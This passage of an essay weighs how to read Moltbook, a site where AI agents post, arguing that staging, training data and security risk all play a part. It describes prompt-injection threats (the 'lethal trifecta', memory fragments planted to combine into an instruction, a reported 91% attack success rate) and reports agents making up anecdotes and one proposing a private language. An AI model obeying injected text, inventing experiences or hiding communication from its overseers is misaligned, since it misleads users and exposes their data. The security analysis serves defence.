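Clark's comparison of Moltbook to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which did fly, fits the scale of the experiment better than anything the agents achieved as a group. Putting agents in one place doesn't make them act together, and later crawls found that Moltbook's agents seldom answered one another.

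The view of Moltbook as a performance is most convincing as a claim that people staged it, even if models wrote every word. An operator can choose the model, write the persona file, send the agent to Moltbook and then decide which of its posts to share. Many operators stood to gain from startling posts because they had a token or an app to promote, or earned advertising income.

However, puppetry is a poor analogy for posts that surprise the operator. One operator, who posts on X as N8 Programs, reported that his agent had "randomly posted" about a conversation with him that never happened. If his account is right, he put the agent on the site but didn't direct it to tell that story. He guessed that 90% of the anecdotes on Moltbook were also made up.

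Training data better explains the invented conversation. Alexander pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that Reddit is a main source of training text, so models should be unusually good at imitating its users. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, made a similar point to the Associated Press about Reddit and science fiction. Reddit posts include made-up stories, and agents writing about themselves can draw on fiction about rebellious machines.

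Alexander's second post offers a rough test of this idea. Some agents and their operators had built copies of other websites. On AgentChan, modelled on the forum 4chan, agents used 4chan's "greentext" style correctly but weren't especially offensive. The setting seems to have changed the format of their posts more than their tone, presumably because the models had been trained to be polite assistants.

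Whether the agents' words matter doesn't depend only on where they came from. Alexander imagines a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair so faithfully that he recruits a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor. By then, it makes little difference to the town that he was acting. Agents can also use borrowed language to describe their real circumstances. Alexander's agent told him that it had connected a Moltbook discussion about memory to the files it was debugging for him.

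The security concerns don't depend on what the posts mean. Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can see private data, reads text from untrusted sources and can send information out. Platformer reports that Palo Alto Networks added persistent memory as a fourth danger, because an attacker could plant several harmless-looking fragments in an agent's memory files that later combine into an instruction. Willison also worried that Moltbook's owner, or anyone who took over the site, could misuse the instructions that agents regularly fetched from it.

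On the first weekend, Lucas Valbuena tested OpenClaw with ZeroLeaks, a security-testing tool, and reported that 91% of the injection attacks succeeded. Results like this depend heavily on the model and the attacks, and simple injections mostly failed in later trials with GPT and Claude models. thezvi agreed that the danger was real but thought nearly all the damage would fall on people who had chosen to take the risk. That seems too optimistic, because an assistant with access to someone's email can also expose the people who write to them.

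These readings are mostly compatible. Suppose an operator tells an agent to go viral. The agent writes a manifesto that borrows from science fiction, a second agent repeats it, and a third follows a malicious link in the text. A person started this, training data shaped the wording, the agents influenced one another, and somebody's computer is at risk.

The claims conflict only when people make them absolute. If people had typed every post, the posts would not be evidence about training data, and Bosworth's explanation would not apply. If agents had organised themselves without help, their operators' prompts and motives wouldn't matter. The security hazard would exist in both cases, because agents would still be reading text from strangers.

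### Where alarm and dismissal went too far

People who feared an uprising were relying on screenshots that others had selected for being frightening. The screenshots did not show whether a request for private channels was typical, whether the agent would act on it or whether other agents would join in, and people needed to know all three to conclude that agents were plotting. thezvi believed that most of Moltbook was real, but his rule was that the more viral a post became, the more likely it was to be fake in some sense.

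Even an unprompted post wouldn't have proved a conspiracy. thezvi reproduces a report that one agent proposed a private language without being prompted by its operator. The agent said it only wanted a more efficient way to communicate. If both statements are true, the agent was just suggesting an idea.

People who dismissed Moltbook made a similar mistake when they generalised from the viral posts to the whole site. If 50 screenshots had become famous and all were fake, they would amount to 0.04% of the roughly 124,000 posts on Moltbook at the start of February. Readers would have good reason to distrust the next screenshot, but they would know almost nothing about the rest of the posts.

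ArtReview drew another unsupported conclusion from Wiz's figure of 17,000 operators, writing that the security researchers' findings "confirm nothing happens on Moltbook that hasn't already been prompted". The number of operators doesn't show what any of them told their agents to do.

"Prompted" is also ambiguous. TechRadar cites a CNBC report that posting seemed to result from explicit human direction for each interaction. This is wrong as a general account, because the heartbeat lets an agent visit and post without a new message from anyone. If "prompted" only means that a person once gave the agent some instructions, then practically every agent was prompted, whether its operator dictates each post or sends the sign-up message and never looks at the site again. Prompting in that sense can't show that nothing on Moltbook was autonomous.

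thezvi also rejected the argument that Moltbook was uninteresting because researchers had seen models behave this way before. He agreed that none of the individual events surprised him, and he found most of the posts boring and clichéd. But expecting a result is different from observing it at this scale, and few people outside the field had seen the earlier experiments.

Calling the site theatre also did not reduce the security risk, because a person can hide a working prompt injection in a fake post.
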